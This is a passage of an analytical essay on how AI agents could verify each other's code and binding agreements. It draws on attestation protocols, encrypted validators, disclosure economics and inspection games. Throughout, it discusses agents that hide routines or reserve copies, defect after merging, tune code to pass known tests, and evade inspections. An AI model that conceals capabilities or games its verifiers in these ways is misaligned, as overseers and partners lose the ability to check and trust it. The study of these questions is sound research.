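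Dai went further and claimed that two AI systems meeting for the first time can prove their source code to each other only if each rebuilds itself from scratch while the other watches. This seems nearly right for strong proofs. Perito and Tsudik's erasure protocol in effect rebuilds a device in place. A chip that signs reports about its code doesn't have to be rebuilt, but the verifier must then trust the manufacturer, which was there when the chip was made. SWATT checked a device's existing memory, but attackers defeated it. Dai's claim is too strong, though, if a verifier only needs enough evidence to act on, which inspecting a running machine can sometimes provide.

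If the agents rebuild themselves separately instead of merging, one of them has to go first. A participant suggested that each new version should be the same as the old one except for an added protocol for making binding agreements. The agent that goes first then isn't committed to anything until the other can make such agreements too.

Agents that are far apart can't easily both watch their successor being built. One proposal would let Alice establish a trusted program on Carol's distant computer. Alice writes code that takes ten seconds to unpack itself on a particular chip and creates a secret key in the process. If a reply using the key arrives in 10.5 seconds, and the fastest known simulation of the chip would take 20, the code probably ran on the real chip. Carol could still cheat with an altered chip or a faster simulation than Alice knows about.

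### Agreeing on a design

Dai treats bargaining as a separate problem and asks only how agents could enforce an agreement. He soon found a difficulty with his first design. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) imagines one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a destructive war.

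Suppose a successor with their combined resources would have a 90% chance of reaching the paperclip goal or an 85% chance of reaching the staple goal. If it maximises the sum of the two scores, it will make only paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. Changing the weights may only make the paperclip AI refuse instead. A coin toss between the goals would give the paperclip AI a 45% chance of success and the staple AI 42.5%, which both might prefer to a war. But the successor would always make paperclips rather than toss the coin, because it would expect a total score of 0.9 from making paperclips and only 0.875 from tossing.

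Standard decision theory never ranks a random mixture above the best outcome in it. Dai concluded that two agents that are rational by this standard may be able to agree only on a successor that isn't. One later suggestion is to choose the weights on the two agents' utilities at random, then have the successor maximise the weighted average. The successor would have to hold both agents' resources before the weights were chosen, because an agent that had already lost the draw would have little reason to transfer its own.

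Different beliefs can cause the same problem. In Dai's second example, two AI systems find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which they could otherwise spend on something worth 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45% chance, so it expects only 1.35 from trying either one and leaves the safe shut. Knowing this, the two systems refuse to merge.

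Agents can avoid both problems by writing the coin toss, or an instruction to try both combinations, directly into the successor's program. This requires more bargaining, and the agents must check more than a single weighted average.

### What the agents keep back

The rules of Dai's game prevent a player from moving after it transfers its resources. A real agent could transfer most of its resources and secretly keep a copy of itself that can still act. If the machine cooperates on behalf of both players and the copy then changes the cheating player's move to defection, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

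The second charity can look at the account to check that the first charity's money has reached the fund, but the account doesn't show what the first charity still has elsewhere. Similarly, both agents may know everything inside the new machine, but the completeness claim now applies to what is outside it. Each has to believe that the other has kept nothing there, such as undeclared computing capacity, that could defeat the agreement.

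How much this matters depends on what they agreed to do. If they agreed only to pay for a well, the first charity's other accounts are harmless, because the fund already has both halves of the cost. If they also agreed that neither would drill a second well that drains the first, the first charity could break that promise with money from a single hidden account. A transfer can guarantee an action that needs only the transferred resources, but to guarantee that an agent won't do something, it must include everything the agent could use to do it.

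In a later discussion, a defender of joint construction replied that the original agents don't have to shut down, because the successor will outcompete them. That is plausible if the originals keep few resources. If two agents start with 100 units each and both transfer 90, the successor has 180 and each original has 10. But the successor's size helps only if the competition lasts long enough, and a small reserve may be enough for one surprise attack.

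The successor could also look for reserves before it acts. Suppose it finds a cheat's reserve with probability *q*, and defects on behalf of the honest player if it does. The cheat then gets 1 when caught and 5 otherwise, an average of 5 − 4*q*. If *q* is above one half, this is less than the 3 the cheat would get by transferring everything. The search doesn't have to be certain to succeed, but somebody has to estimate *q* for assets that an opponent has tried to hide.

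A leftover copy with no money or equipment can do little unless it still knows the password to something its owner transferred. The successor should therefore change every password and key it receives.

### Who checks the workshop

The agents also need trustworthy cameras, compilers and chips, so the regress of checkers also applies to the construction site. Dai acknowledged that he was assuming the technology existed. In his first message, he had considered minds that can't merge but can modify themselves to share a goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. He noticed that this process might stop once only two groups were left, because he could see nobody to act as the third party.

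Two agents can do some checking without a third party by building several copies and choosing among them at random, a technique known as cut-and-choose. Suppose they build 20 supposedly identical machines, pick one to keep by a fair draw, and take the other 19 apart. If one agent has sabotaged a single machine, there is a 95% chance that they dismantle it. If it has sabotaged two or more, they are certain to dismantle at least one. Testing one chip doesn't show that another is safe, but the draw partly overcomes this problem because the saboteur can't know which machine will be kept. The technique works only if the agents would recognise the sabotage when they saw it and neither can influence the draw.

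### Delegates in a sealed arena

Agents that don't want to merge could send delegates. Each agent writes a program to negotiate on its behalf and submits it to a sealed arena, where the programs can read and reason about each other. The arena reveals only their verdict. A delegate that is easy to understand is more likely to get a deal, so the agents have a reason to write simple ones. The agents themselves can remain as inscrutable as they like, and could even be people.

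In a related arrangement, which the economist Robin Hanson calls a spur safe, copies of the two agents examine each other's code in a sealed computer. Each copy may send its owner one of three messages (accept the contract, reject it, or perhaps accept it), and the computer then deletes nearly everything else. Both agents must trust the computer, which holds much secret information while it runs. The result can also reveal information, because an agent that accepts a poor deal shows that its alternatives were probably worse.

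A critic of the arena objected that a principal could send a delegate that doesn't know the principal's real goals, let it win the best possible terms, and break the agreement later. The arena's defender replied that the discussion of delegates assumes both sides will respect the verdict, and that establishing this is a separate problem. This reply concedes the point that matters most to a verifier, because proofs about a delegate apply to its principal only if something binds the principal to the verdict. Dai's successor avoids this problem for the resources it holds, because it carries out the agreement itself. The charities could combine the two methods by first paying their money into the fund, which would then spend it according to the arena's verdict.

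### One bit from encrypted code

An agent may have a good reason to keep its code secret. Most agents would give in to a large enough threat, but they would like others to believe that they never give in, so that nobody threatens them. A verifier that reads an agent's code can learn exactly how large a threat must be to work.

A protocol based on fully homomorphic encryption tries to reveal only whether the code is trustworthy. This kind of encryption lets somebody run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it, and the output is encrypted too. If A wants to convince B, they exchange three messages:

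1. A encrypts its source code with its own secret key and sends it to B.
2. B runs a validator, a program that tests the code for some property, on the encrypted text. The validator outputs 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, and signs the answer with B's secret key. B can't read the encrypted result, so it sends it to A.
3. A decrypts the result, checks that it contains only a 0 or a 1 and a signature, and sends it back.

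B recognises its own signature, which A can't forge, so B knows the answer came from its validator. The signature should also cover a fresh random number, or A could reuse a signed 1 that it got earlier for different code.

A can check that the answer is a single bit, but it can't see what B tested. B could test whether A would give in to a threat of a certain size, rather than whether A is trustworthy. If there are 1,024 possibilities for the smallest threat that would work, B can halve the number that remain with each run and find the exact one in ten runs. B can't get further bits without A's help by comparing other encrypted outputs with one that it knows to be a 1, because good encryption adds randomness that makes two encryptions of the same bit look different.

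The protocol's author found no way to assure both agents that B had run the agreed validator. A zero-knowledge proof would address this, because A would construct the proof itself and both agents would know which property it covered. But A would know the test in advance and could write its code to pass, much as Volkswagen designed its software around published emissions tests.

The author also admits that the protocol doesn't show that A runs the code it encrypted, and leaves that aside as a separate problem. The first charity could encrypt the March program, receive a signed 1 and keep running the June program, which never pays anybody.

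## An agent that cannot prove it has nothing more to show

Suppose every file the first charity shows is genuine and everything it says about a file is true, so it can choose only how much to show. The second charity has to decide what to believe about the rest. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, usually with a seller or a company as the discloser. Their best-known result is that the discloser gains nothing by withholding evidence, but it depends on an assumption that fails for hidden routines.

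### Why a blank label means an empty box

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller may label a box with a minimum, such as "at least six apples", or leave the label blank, but may not lie. A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with a blank label is empty.

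Suppose buyers assume that a box with a blank label holds the average number of apples, 50. Every seller with more than 50 then does better to state the number. If all numbers were equally likely, the blank boxes now hold 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 state theirs too. The average falls to 12.5, then about 6, then about 3, until only the seller with an empty box has no reason to state the number. Economists call this unravelling.

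Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, has a short proof that covers any number of facts about a product. Let θ be the product's quality, *x* everything the salesman knows, and *r*(*x*) his report. He could always report *x* exactly, so he chooses a vaguer report only if the buyer's estimate after it is at least as high:

$$E[\theta\mid x]\ \le\ E[\theta\mid r(x)]\quad\text{for every }x.$$

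A buyer who understands how the salesman chooses his reports estimates the product's quality correctly on average. Since the estimate is never below the true quality and the two have the same average, they must be equal. The salesman therefore never makes the product look better than it is.

The buyer doesn't need any experience with the seller. As Grossman stresses, the buyer only has to ask which sellers would gain by saying so little. An agent can ask the same about another agent at their first meeting.

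However, unravelling requires the discloser's reward to rise whenever the verifier's opinion of it does. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, points out that unravelling can fail if the verifier only accepts or rejects. If the average agent is good enough to accept, there is an equilibrium in which nobody discloses anything and the verifier accepts everybody, because even the best agent can't do better than being accepted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second charity cooperates if it is more than one third sure that the first is honest. If three quarters of charities were honest, it would cooperate even if the first disclosed nothing.

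Limited attention can also prevent full disclosure. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. In Lipman's example, a seller can show only one feature of a product. If the seller picks any good feature at random, the buyer learns only that at least one is good. If the seller always shows the first good feature on an agreed list, the buyer also learns that all the earlier ones are bad. A verifier with time for ten files out of a thousand could likewise learn more by agreeing on an order with the discloser than by letting it choose freely.

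### The pianist and the landlord

Unravelling starts with the seller of 100 apples, who can prove that the box is full. If the best agents can't prove that they are the best, they can't separate themselves from the others. Milgrom openly assumes that the buyer can verify both facts about the product and the statement "I have reported everything I know". That statement is the completeness claim, so the theorem assumes that the buyer can verify what the second charity wants to find out.

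Lipman uses the example of a pianist to show how the assumption can fail. A pianist can prove that she plays by playing. Somebody who can't play has no way to prove it, because a pianist could also refuse to play or hit the wrong notes. This isn't a problem for an orchestra hiring a pianist, because applicants who can play will show it and the orchestra can safely assume that the others can't. But if a landlord wants a tenant who can't play, every applicant will say that she can't, and the landlord won't be able to tell which of them are pianists.

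For the second charity, a hidden routine is like the ability to play. An agent that has one can prove it by running it, but an agent without one can't prove its absence, because an agent hiding one would also produce nothing. In another of Lipman's examples, a person with $20 can prove that she has at least $10 but not that she has no more hidden. A verifier that uses puzzles to measure a computer's capacity faces the same limitation.

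### What honest agents lose

Suppose an agent is worth 100 to the second charity if it has no hidden routine and 20 if it has one. One agent in four has one, and the second charity pays each agent what it believes the agent is worth. An agent that reveals a routine gets 20. Silence pays more, since every honest agent is silent too, so nobody reveals anything. The payment for silence is therefore

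$$0.75\times100+0.25\times20=80.$$

Assuming the worst about a silent agent would be a mistake here, because three out of four agents would be valued at 20 when they are worth 100.

The second charity breaks even on average, since it pays the agents' average worth of 80. The cost falls on the three honest agents, who each get 20 less than they are worth, while the fourth agent gets 60 more than it is worth.

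An honest agent can't remove this discount by opening more files, because an agent with a hidden routine could show all the same things and leave the routine out. The size of the discount depends on how common hidden routines are, which no agent can change alone. If only one agent in ten had one, silence would be worth 92.

Honest agents may leave. If they can get 85 elsewhere, they turn down 80, and only the agents with hidden routines remain. Economists call this the lemons problem, after a 1970 article by George Akerlof. As Milgrom summarises it, owners of good used cars keep them when the going price is too low.

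If the verifier can only accept or reject, honest agents may get nothing. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, imagines a regulator that certifies aircraft designs, half of which are good. Two thirds of the makers of bad designs hold evidence of a fault, such as a failure during a test flight. The other makers hold no evidence. The regulator approves a design only if it is at least two thirds sure that the design is good. If every maker with evidence of a fault showed it, a design submitted without evidence would have a three-quarters chance of being good, and the regulator would approve it. But then the makers with evidence would hide it, and the probability would fall back to one half. In every equilibrium the regulator rejects all designs, including the good ones.

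### Giving honest agents something to show

One remedy is a test that a cheat is very unlikely to pass, such as Perito and Tsudik's erasure test. If taking the test takes little effort, honest owners will take it, and the second charity can treat a refusal as a bad sign. Unravelling then works again, but only for the device under test.

An agent can also offer a warranty. Grossman notes that a doctor may know he is the best in the world and have no way to prove it at a reasonable cost, but he can promise to pay if the illness returns. An agent could likewise promise to pay the second charity 80 if a hidden routine ever acts. An honest agent expects this promise to cost nothing, and the second charity can pay the agent the full 100, since the charity will end up with 100 either way. In Grossman's model, good and bad sellers all offer a full warranty, and buyers suspect anybody who offers less.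 The warranty covers only harm that both sides can observe afterwards, and the agent must still have the money when the charity claims it. A missing payment for a well would be easy to observe, but a routine that copied the second charity's donor list might never be discovered.

Finally, another party may have a reason to expose a false claim. Lipman describes a dispute about damages in which one lawyer wants a high award and has no evidence, while the other wants a low award and can disprove any single false figure. The first lawyer names a figure. If the second lawyer disproves it, the judge adopts the second lawyer's figure. Otherwise, the judge accepts the first lawyer's. The first lawyer then does best to name the true figure, because nobody can disprove it.

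A rival or a former employee could play the second lawyer's part for the charities. Because such a person wants to expose any hidden routine, their silence is much better evidence of the agent's honesty than the agent's own silence. If they would find and expose a hidden routine 80% of the time and nobody comes forward, the probability that the agent is honest rises from 75% to about 94%, and the payment to a silent agent rises from 80 to 95.

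### When there may be nothing to disclose

The apple seller's customers know the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In the version of Dye's model that Lipman presents, an agent has conclusive evidence of its value with probability *q*, and otherwise has none. The verifier can't tell an agent with nothing to show from one that is hiding a poor result.

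Let *v*\* be the value that the verifier puts on a silent agent. Agents with evidence show it if they are worth more than *v*\* and hide it otherwise. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the silent group contains two kinds of agent. A share 1 − *q* of all agents has no evidence and is worth ½ on average. A share *qv*\* is hiding evidence and is worth *v*\*/2 on average. The verifier's valuation has to equal the average of the whole group:

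$$v^*=\frac{(1-q)\cdot\tfrac12+qv^*\cdot\tfrac{v^*}{2}}{(1-q)+qv^*}.$$

Multiplying out gives *qv*\*² + 2(1 − *q*)*v*\* − (1 − *q*) = 0, and the positive solution is

$$v^*=\frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}.$$

| Agents that hold evidence | Value below which they hide it | Agents that stay silent | Silent agents that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
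| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The threshold reaches zero only when every agent holds evidence, as in the apple example. Otherwise, the verifier undervalues agents that really have nothing to show, because it can't tell them from agents that are hiding something. They are worth 0.5 on average, but when 99% of agents hold evidence, the verifier values them at 0.09.

Being able to stay silent can also affect what agents build. In another of Lipman's examples, a manager who cares only about today's share price chooses between a safe project worth 4 and a gamble worth 6 or 0 with equal probability. If investors expect the safe project, they value a silent firm at 4. A manager who secretly gambles can announce a 6 if she has proof of it, and otherwise say nothing and be valued at 4. Her firm's average valuation is then above 4, even though the gamble is worth only 3 on average. An agent that will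 be judged on what it chooses to show might similarly prefer a program whose successes are easy to prove and whose failures are easy to hide.

Disclosing a decision procedure differs from Dye's model in who holds the evidence. In his model, many good agents can prove their value, so the verifier learns more as evidence becomes more common. With hidden routines, only the bad agents have anything to reveal, and none of them would reveal it. The verifier therefore values a silent agent at 80 whether all the bad agents could document their routines or none could.

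Dye's evidence is also conclusive, unlike a folder of programs. An example in *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) is closer to the charities' situation. A professor shows the dean a letter accepting one of his papers. Of all professors, 20% have only an acceptance letter and are worth a salary of 102, while 5% have both an acceptance and a rejection letter and are worth 42. Both groups show only the acceptance letter, so the dean pays them the average, 90. Like the acceptance letter, the March program is genuine and favourable, but a charity with a cancelling script could show it too.

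### Promising a reward in advance

So far the verifier has decided what to pay after seeing the evidence. It could instead commit to a rule in advance, such as a generous payment to any agent that confesses to a hidden routine. Hart, Kremer and Perry prove that in a broad class of situations, which they call evidence games, even the best such rule leaves the verifier no better off than deciding afterwards.

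In the simplest example, half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. The dean wants to pay each professor what he is worth. Without a binding rule, professors with good evidence show it and get 90, and those with bad evidence hide it. Everyone who shows no evidence is then paid 50, the average value of that group.

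To make professors reveal bad evidence, the dean would have to promise to pay at least as much for it as for silence. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with no evidence, so the dean would do better to lower the salary for bad evidence or raise the salary for silence until the two were equal. The best equal salary is 50, the same as the dean paid without a rule.

An agent with more evidence can pass for one with less, but not the other way round. Hart and colleagues conclude that a reward rule can separate the two only if more evidence goes with higher worth. An agent with a hidden routine has more to show than an honest agent but is worth less. To get a confession, the second charity would have to pay at least as much for it as for silence, so its best rule still pays 80 for both.

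The theorem has four conditions:

1. The agent can show all of its evidence or only part of it, but can't forge any.
2. Every agent wants the highest possible reward, whatever evidence it holds.
3. Whatever the verifier believes, one reward suits it best, and it likes other rewards less the further they are from that one.
4. An agent that would get the same reward for the whole truth as for part of it tells the whole truth, and there is a tiny chance that it does so anyway.

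Hart and colleagues call an equilibrium truth-leaning if it meets the fourth condition. Without that condition, the dean could pay everybody the overall average of 60 and ignore all evidence. Nobody would show an acceptance letter, because the dean would assume that a rejection letter went with it. Under the fourth condition, the dean has to take an unexpected acceptance letter at face value and pay 102, so this arrangement is no longer an equilibrium. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) shows that a different requirement, roughly that no group of agents would gain by changing their disclosures together, leads to the same payoffs in nearly all evidence games. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on a special preference for truth.

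Hart and colleagues apply the theorem to the right to remain silent. In the United States, a jury may not hold a defendant's silence against him. Hart and colleagues argue that courts shouldn't bind themselves to this rule, because under the best binding rule a jury would draw the same conclusions from silence as a rational observer. Like a missing proof about a program, silence is weak evidence of guilt if few innocent people could prove their innocence.

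#### When a promise does help

The third condition fails if the verifier can only accept or reject. In Jiang's aircraft example, no truth-leaning equilibrium exists. A maker that expects rejection either way should show its bad evidence. But if all makers showed their bad evidence, the regulator would start approving silent makers, and those with bad evidence would want to hide it again.

The second condition may fail for hidden routines, because an agent that keeps one may want different things from an honest agent. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) shows that a promise can then help the verifier. Its counterexample has three possible rewards and two types of agent, one of which holds unfavourable evidence. Suppose both types value the bottom reward at 0 and the top reward at 1, but the type with the evidence values the middle reward at 0.75 and the other type values it at 0.5.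 The verifier promises the middle reward to any agent that shows the unfavourable evidence, and a lottery with a 75% chance of the top reward and a 25% chance of the bottom one to everybody else. The agent with the evidence values both options equally, so it is willing to reveal it. The other agent prefers the lottery to the middle reward, and the verifier gains by rewarding that agent more. The promise has to be binding, because once the verifier had seen the unfavourable evidence, it would rather give the bottom reward.

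People also behave differently from the agents in the theorem. Bates White, a consulting firm, describes a test where binding rules did change the outcome. The researchers attribute this to an aversion to lying, which may lead people to reveal bad evidence even if it lowers their reward. An evaluator who can commit in advance can design the rewards with that in mind. It is hard to say whether a program would share this aversion.

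The theorem also assumes that the verifier can respond to a confession only by setting the reward. If the second charity could have a confessed script deleted, the agent would be worth 100 afterwards, so paying 80 for the confession would be worthwhile. But an agent that profits from its script would want more for confessing than it is paid for staying silent. If the second charity offered more, honest agents could install a script just to be paid for confessing to it.

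## An inspector who must act without certainty

The second charity will rarely be certain that the first has no hidden routine, but it still has to decide whether to send its money. The one-third threshold from the earlier examples is a special case of a general formula. Write *T* for what a cheat gets from a partner who cooperates, *R* for what each gets when both cooperate, *P* for what each gets when both defect, and *S* for what a cheated partner gets. In the game used so far, these are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If an honest partner cooperates only when the verifier does, cooperating pays once the probability of honesty exceeds

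$$\frac{P-S}{R-S}=\frac{1-0}{3-0}=\frac13.$$

The one half that deterred agents from keeping back a reserve also follows from the payoffs. If the verifier defects whenever it finds a hidden routine, concealing one stops paying once the probability of detection exceeds

$$\frac{T-R}{T-P}=\frac{5-3}{5-1}=\frac12.$$

Higher stakes raise both thresholds. If being cheated would bankrupt the second charity, so that *S* is −9, it has to be 83% sure before it cooperates. If a successful cheat would get 21, the chance of detection has to exceed 90%.

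An inspection is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision. Suppose inspecting lowers the second charity's payoff by 0.1, finds 80% of hidden routines and never raises a false alarm. If the second charity is 99% sure that the first is honest, inspecting prevents an average loss of only 0.008, so it should cooperate without inspecting. If it is only 5% sure, a clean result would raise its confidence to just 21%, which is too low to justify cooperating, so it should defect without inspecting. With these numbers, inspecting is best when the probability of honesty is between about 14% and 87.5%.

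### When checking costs something

That calculation treats the probability of honesty as given, but a discloser that expects no inspection has more reason to cheat. The table shows the payoffs when the first charity decides whether to conceal a routine and the second decides whether to inspect. The first charity's payoff comes first.

| | Second charity doesn't inspect | Second charity inspects |
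|---|---|---|
| **First charity is honest** | 3, 3 | 3, 2.9 |
| **First charity conceals a routine** | 5, 0 | 1.8, 0.7 |

In the last cell, the inspection finds the routine 80% of the time, and both charities then get 1. Otherwise the first charity gets 5 and the second gets 0. The first charity therefore averages 1.8 and the second averages 0.8, or 0.7 after subtracting 0.1 for the inspection.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the first charity is always honest, the second loses 0.1 on every inspection for no benefit and does better to stop. Once it stops, the first charity gets 5 by concealing a routine. The second then does better to inspect, which makes honesty the first charity's better choice again. So full honesty can't last when inspecting lowers the second charity's payoff, because it removes the reason for the inspections that keep the first charity honest.

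Rasmusen (2005) gives a textbook example with the same cycle. A government wants to help a pauper only if he looks for work, and the pauper would rather not look if help comes anyway. In the only equilibrium with Rasmusen's payoffs, the government helps half the time and the pauper looks for work a fifth of the time.

The charities' game has a similar equilibrium, in which each side acts at random and leaves the other indifferent. Let *c* be the probability of concealment and *i* the probability of inspection. The second charity is indifferent when

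$$3(1-c)=2.9(1-c)+0.7c,\quad\text{so } c=0.125,$$

and the first is indifferent when

$$3=5(1-i)+1.8i,\quad\text{so } i=0.625.$$

The first charity therefore conceals a routine in 12.5% of cases, and the second inspects in 62.5%. An inspection finds 80% of concealed routines, so the overall chance of detection is 50%, the deterrence threshold. The second charity loses its money in about 6% of cases and gets 2.625 on average.

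The concealment rate is the cost of an inspection divided by its detection rate, or 0.1/0.8 = 12.5%, so it doesn't depend on the profit from cheating. If a successful cheat got 6 instead of 5, inspections would rise to 75%, but concealment would stay at 12.5%. A fine for cheating would reduce inspections and also leave the concealment rate unchanged. To make concealment rarer, the second charity needs inspections that are cheaper or detect more. If an inspection cost 0.02, the concealment rate would fall to 2.5%.

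There is also a worse equilibrium, in which the second charity expects almost everybody to cheat, so it defects without inspecting and both get 1. When inspections find fewer than half of all hidden routines, this is the only outcome for two self-interested charities, because even inspecting every time wouldn't deter a cheat.

### Promising to inspect

The second charity can do better if it commits to inspecting 65% of the time. Concealing a routine then yields 2.92 on average, so the first charity is honest. The second gets 3 minus an average inspection cost of 0.065, or 2.935, compared with 2.625 when it couldn't commit. Committing to inspect every time would yield slightly less, 2.9, because the extra inspections wouldn't deter any more concealment.

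Hart and colleagues found that a promise made in advance doesn't help a verifier in their evidence games, but their verifier gets its evidence for free. Here the promise helps because it makes the second charity pay for inspections it would rather skip. Every inspection under the promise will find nothing, and after a few years a treasurer may ask why the charity still pays for them. The charity could pay an outside inspector in advance and let a public lottery decide when the inspector visits.

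### Time to check one thing out of two

An inspector may be short of time rather than money. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) describes an employer who wants to hire an applicant only if he did well in both of his previous jobs, but has time to call only one former employer. The applicant knows how he did and wants the job either way. The table shows how often three rules lead to the wrong decision about each kind of applicant.

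| Applicant's record | Reject everybody | Always ask about the first job | Ask about one job at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good in both jobs | always wrong | right | right |
| Good only in the first | right | always wrong | wrong half the time |
| Good only in the second | right | right | wrong half the time |
| Bad in both | right | right | right |

In each column, the error probabilities add up to 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can bring the total for the first three rows below 1, however it uses what the applicant says. When an applicant with two good records makes his statement, the employer is wrong if she rejects him. If she asks only about the first job, an applicant who did well only there could have said the same thing and passed. If she asks only about the second, an applicant who did well only in that job could have done the same. Every possible response is therefore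 wrong for at least one of the three applicants, and the probabilities of the responses add up to 1, so the three error probabilities total at least 1.

How much this matters depends on how common each kind of applicant is. If 70% are good in both jobs and the other three kinds make up 10% each, asking about one job at random leads to the wrong decision 10% of the time. Rejecting everybody is wrong 70% of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein show that when there are two facts and time to check only one, the better of these two rules is wrong at most a third of the time.

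Now suppose the first charity has two computers and the second has time to inspect only one. Always asking the applicant about his first job can work as well as choosing a job at random, because he can't change his record. But the first charity can choose where to put its script, so if the second always inspects computer A, the script will be on computer B. Choosing at random finds a single script half the time, which is just enough that the first charity neither gains nor loses on average by cheating. With three computers and time to inspect one, the chance falls to a third, and the first charity gains on average by cheating.

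Letting the discloser choose what the verifier checks sometimes helps. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, each of two facts is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and the listener wants to accept if the sum is at least 1. If he always checks the first number and accepts when it is at least a half, he is wrong a quarter of the time. If he lets the speaker pick a number to show and accepts when it is at least two thirds, he is wrong only a sixth of the time. This works because a high number partly makes up for a low one. A clean computer doesn't make up for one with a script on it, so the first charity shouldn't choose which computer the second inspects.

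Glazer and Rubinstein's listener doesn't have to bind himself to the best rule. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common and those with two bad records admit it, since they can't pass anyway. Of the applicants who claim two good records, a third are telling the truth, a third did badly in the first job and a third did badly in the second. The employer is wrong a third of the time whether he asks about the first job, asks about the second or rejects the applicant without asking, so he has nothing to gain by departing from the random rule.

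That result assumes that a check always reveals the truth. *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* shows that the result can fail when evidence may be inaccurate. The second charity's inspections cost money and miss a fifth of hidden routines, so it would benefit from being able to commit.

### Commitments seen through noise

The second charity's promise to inspect deters the first only if the first knows about it. So the second charity has to disclose something about its own decision procedure, and the first has to judge whether to believe the disclosure.

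Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what a commitment is worth when the other side sees it slightly imperfectly. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested his answer with a game based on two competing firms. The leader first chooses a large or a small output. The follower then decides whether to give way or compete. The leader's payoff comes first:

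| | Follower gives way | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses large** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader chooses small** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader should choose a large output. The follower then does best to give way, and the leader gets 4.80. After a small output, the follower would compete and the leader would get only 3.20, so the ability to commit is worth 1.60 to the leader.

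Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader chose large, it will treat a report of "small" as one of the rare errors and still give way. But then the leader can choose small and get 6.40, so the follower was wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium without random choices, the leader chooses small, the follower ignores the report and competes, and the leader gets 3.20. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

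*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that the conclusion changes if the players may choose at random. Bagwell's game then always has another equilibrium, which comes close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's version, with an error rate of 1%, the leader chooses large 99% of the time. The follower gives way after a report of "large", and 49% of the time after a report of "small". Because the leader occasionally chooses small, the follower has a reason to take the report seriously. The noise lowers the leader's average payoff by less than 0.02, to about 4.78. With an error rate of 10%, the leader still gets 4.60.

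In Huck and Müller's experiment, 20 pairs of students played each version for five rounds, with new partners every time. These are the numbers of leaders who chose large:

| Error rate | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With 10% noise, the first round looked roughly as Bagwell's result suggests, but the leaders soon learned that they did better by committing. There was no such trend without noise, and Huck and Müller attributed this to the students' boredom with a game they had understood by the second round.

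Theorists still disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, examined many models of learning and evolution and found that almost all allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage. A small cost of observing the leader can have the same effect as noise. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games a follower who has to pay even a little to observe the leader gets the same payoffs as if it couldn't observe the leader at all. Commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that commitment can also keep its full value in contests where the follower decides how much to spend on a more precise observation.

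Bagwell's argument assumes a follower who is certain before any report arrives. If the first charity is certain that the second has paid its inspector, it will dismiss any rumour that the second hasn't, so the second can save the fee. But a verifier that doubts the discloser lacks that certainty, so slight noise reduces the value of a disclosure only slightly. For example, if one charity in eight conceals a routine, a clean inspection raises the probability that a charity is honest from 87.5% to about 97%, even though the inspection misses a fifth of concealed routines.

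### Contracts that nobody else can see

A discloser can also deliberately hide a second commitment. Suppose the first charity hires a manager to make its payments and shows the second charity her contract. If she keeps the money after the second charity has paid, she owes her employer a penalty of 3. Under that contract alone, she should pay. But the first charity may also have promised her in a private letter to refund the penalty and add a bonus of 1. She then does better to keep the money, and the first charity gets 5 − 1 = 4, more than the 3 it would get by honouring the agreement.

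The letter is the economic counterpart of a hidden routine, because everything in the published contract is true except the claim that it is complete. In 1991, the economist Michael Katz examined whether contracts that outsiders can't observe can commit anybody to anything. The published contract in this example commits nobody, because the two people who signed it can privately cancel its effect and both gain by doing so.

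The result is different if the manager has to pay the penalty to a hospital. To make cheating worth her while, the first charity would have to reimburse the full 3 from its own funds, which leaves it with at most 2. No private letter can then benefit both the manager and the first charity, so the second charity doesn't need to know whether there is a letter, as long as it can be sure that neither of them gets the penalty back.

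Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about this problem for programs. In their model of partial transparency, a transparency map determines what the opponent believes about each submitted program. This belief assigns a probability to every program the opponent could be facing. At one extreme, it assigns all the probability to the right program. At the other, every program produces the same belief, so the opponent learns nothing.

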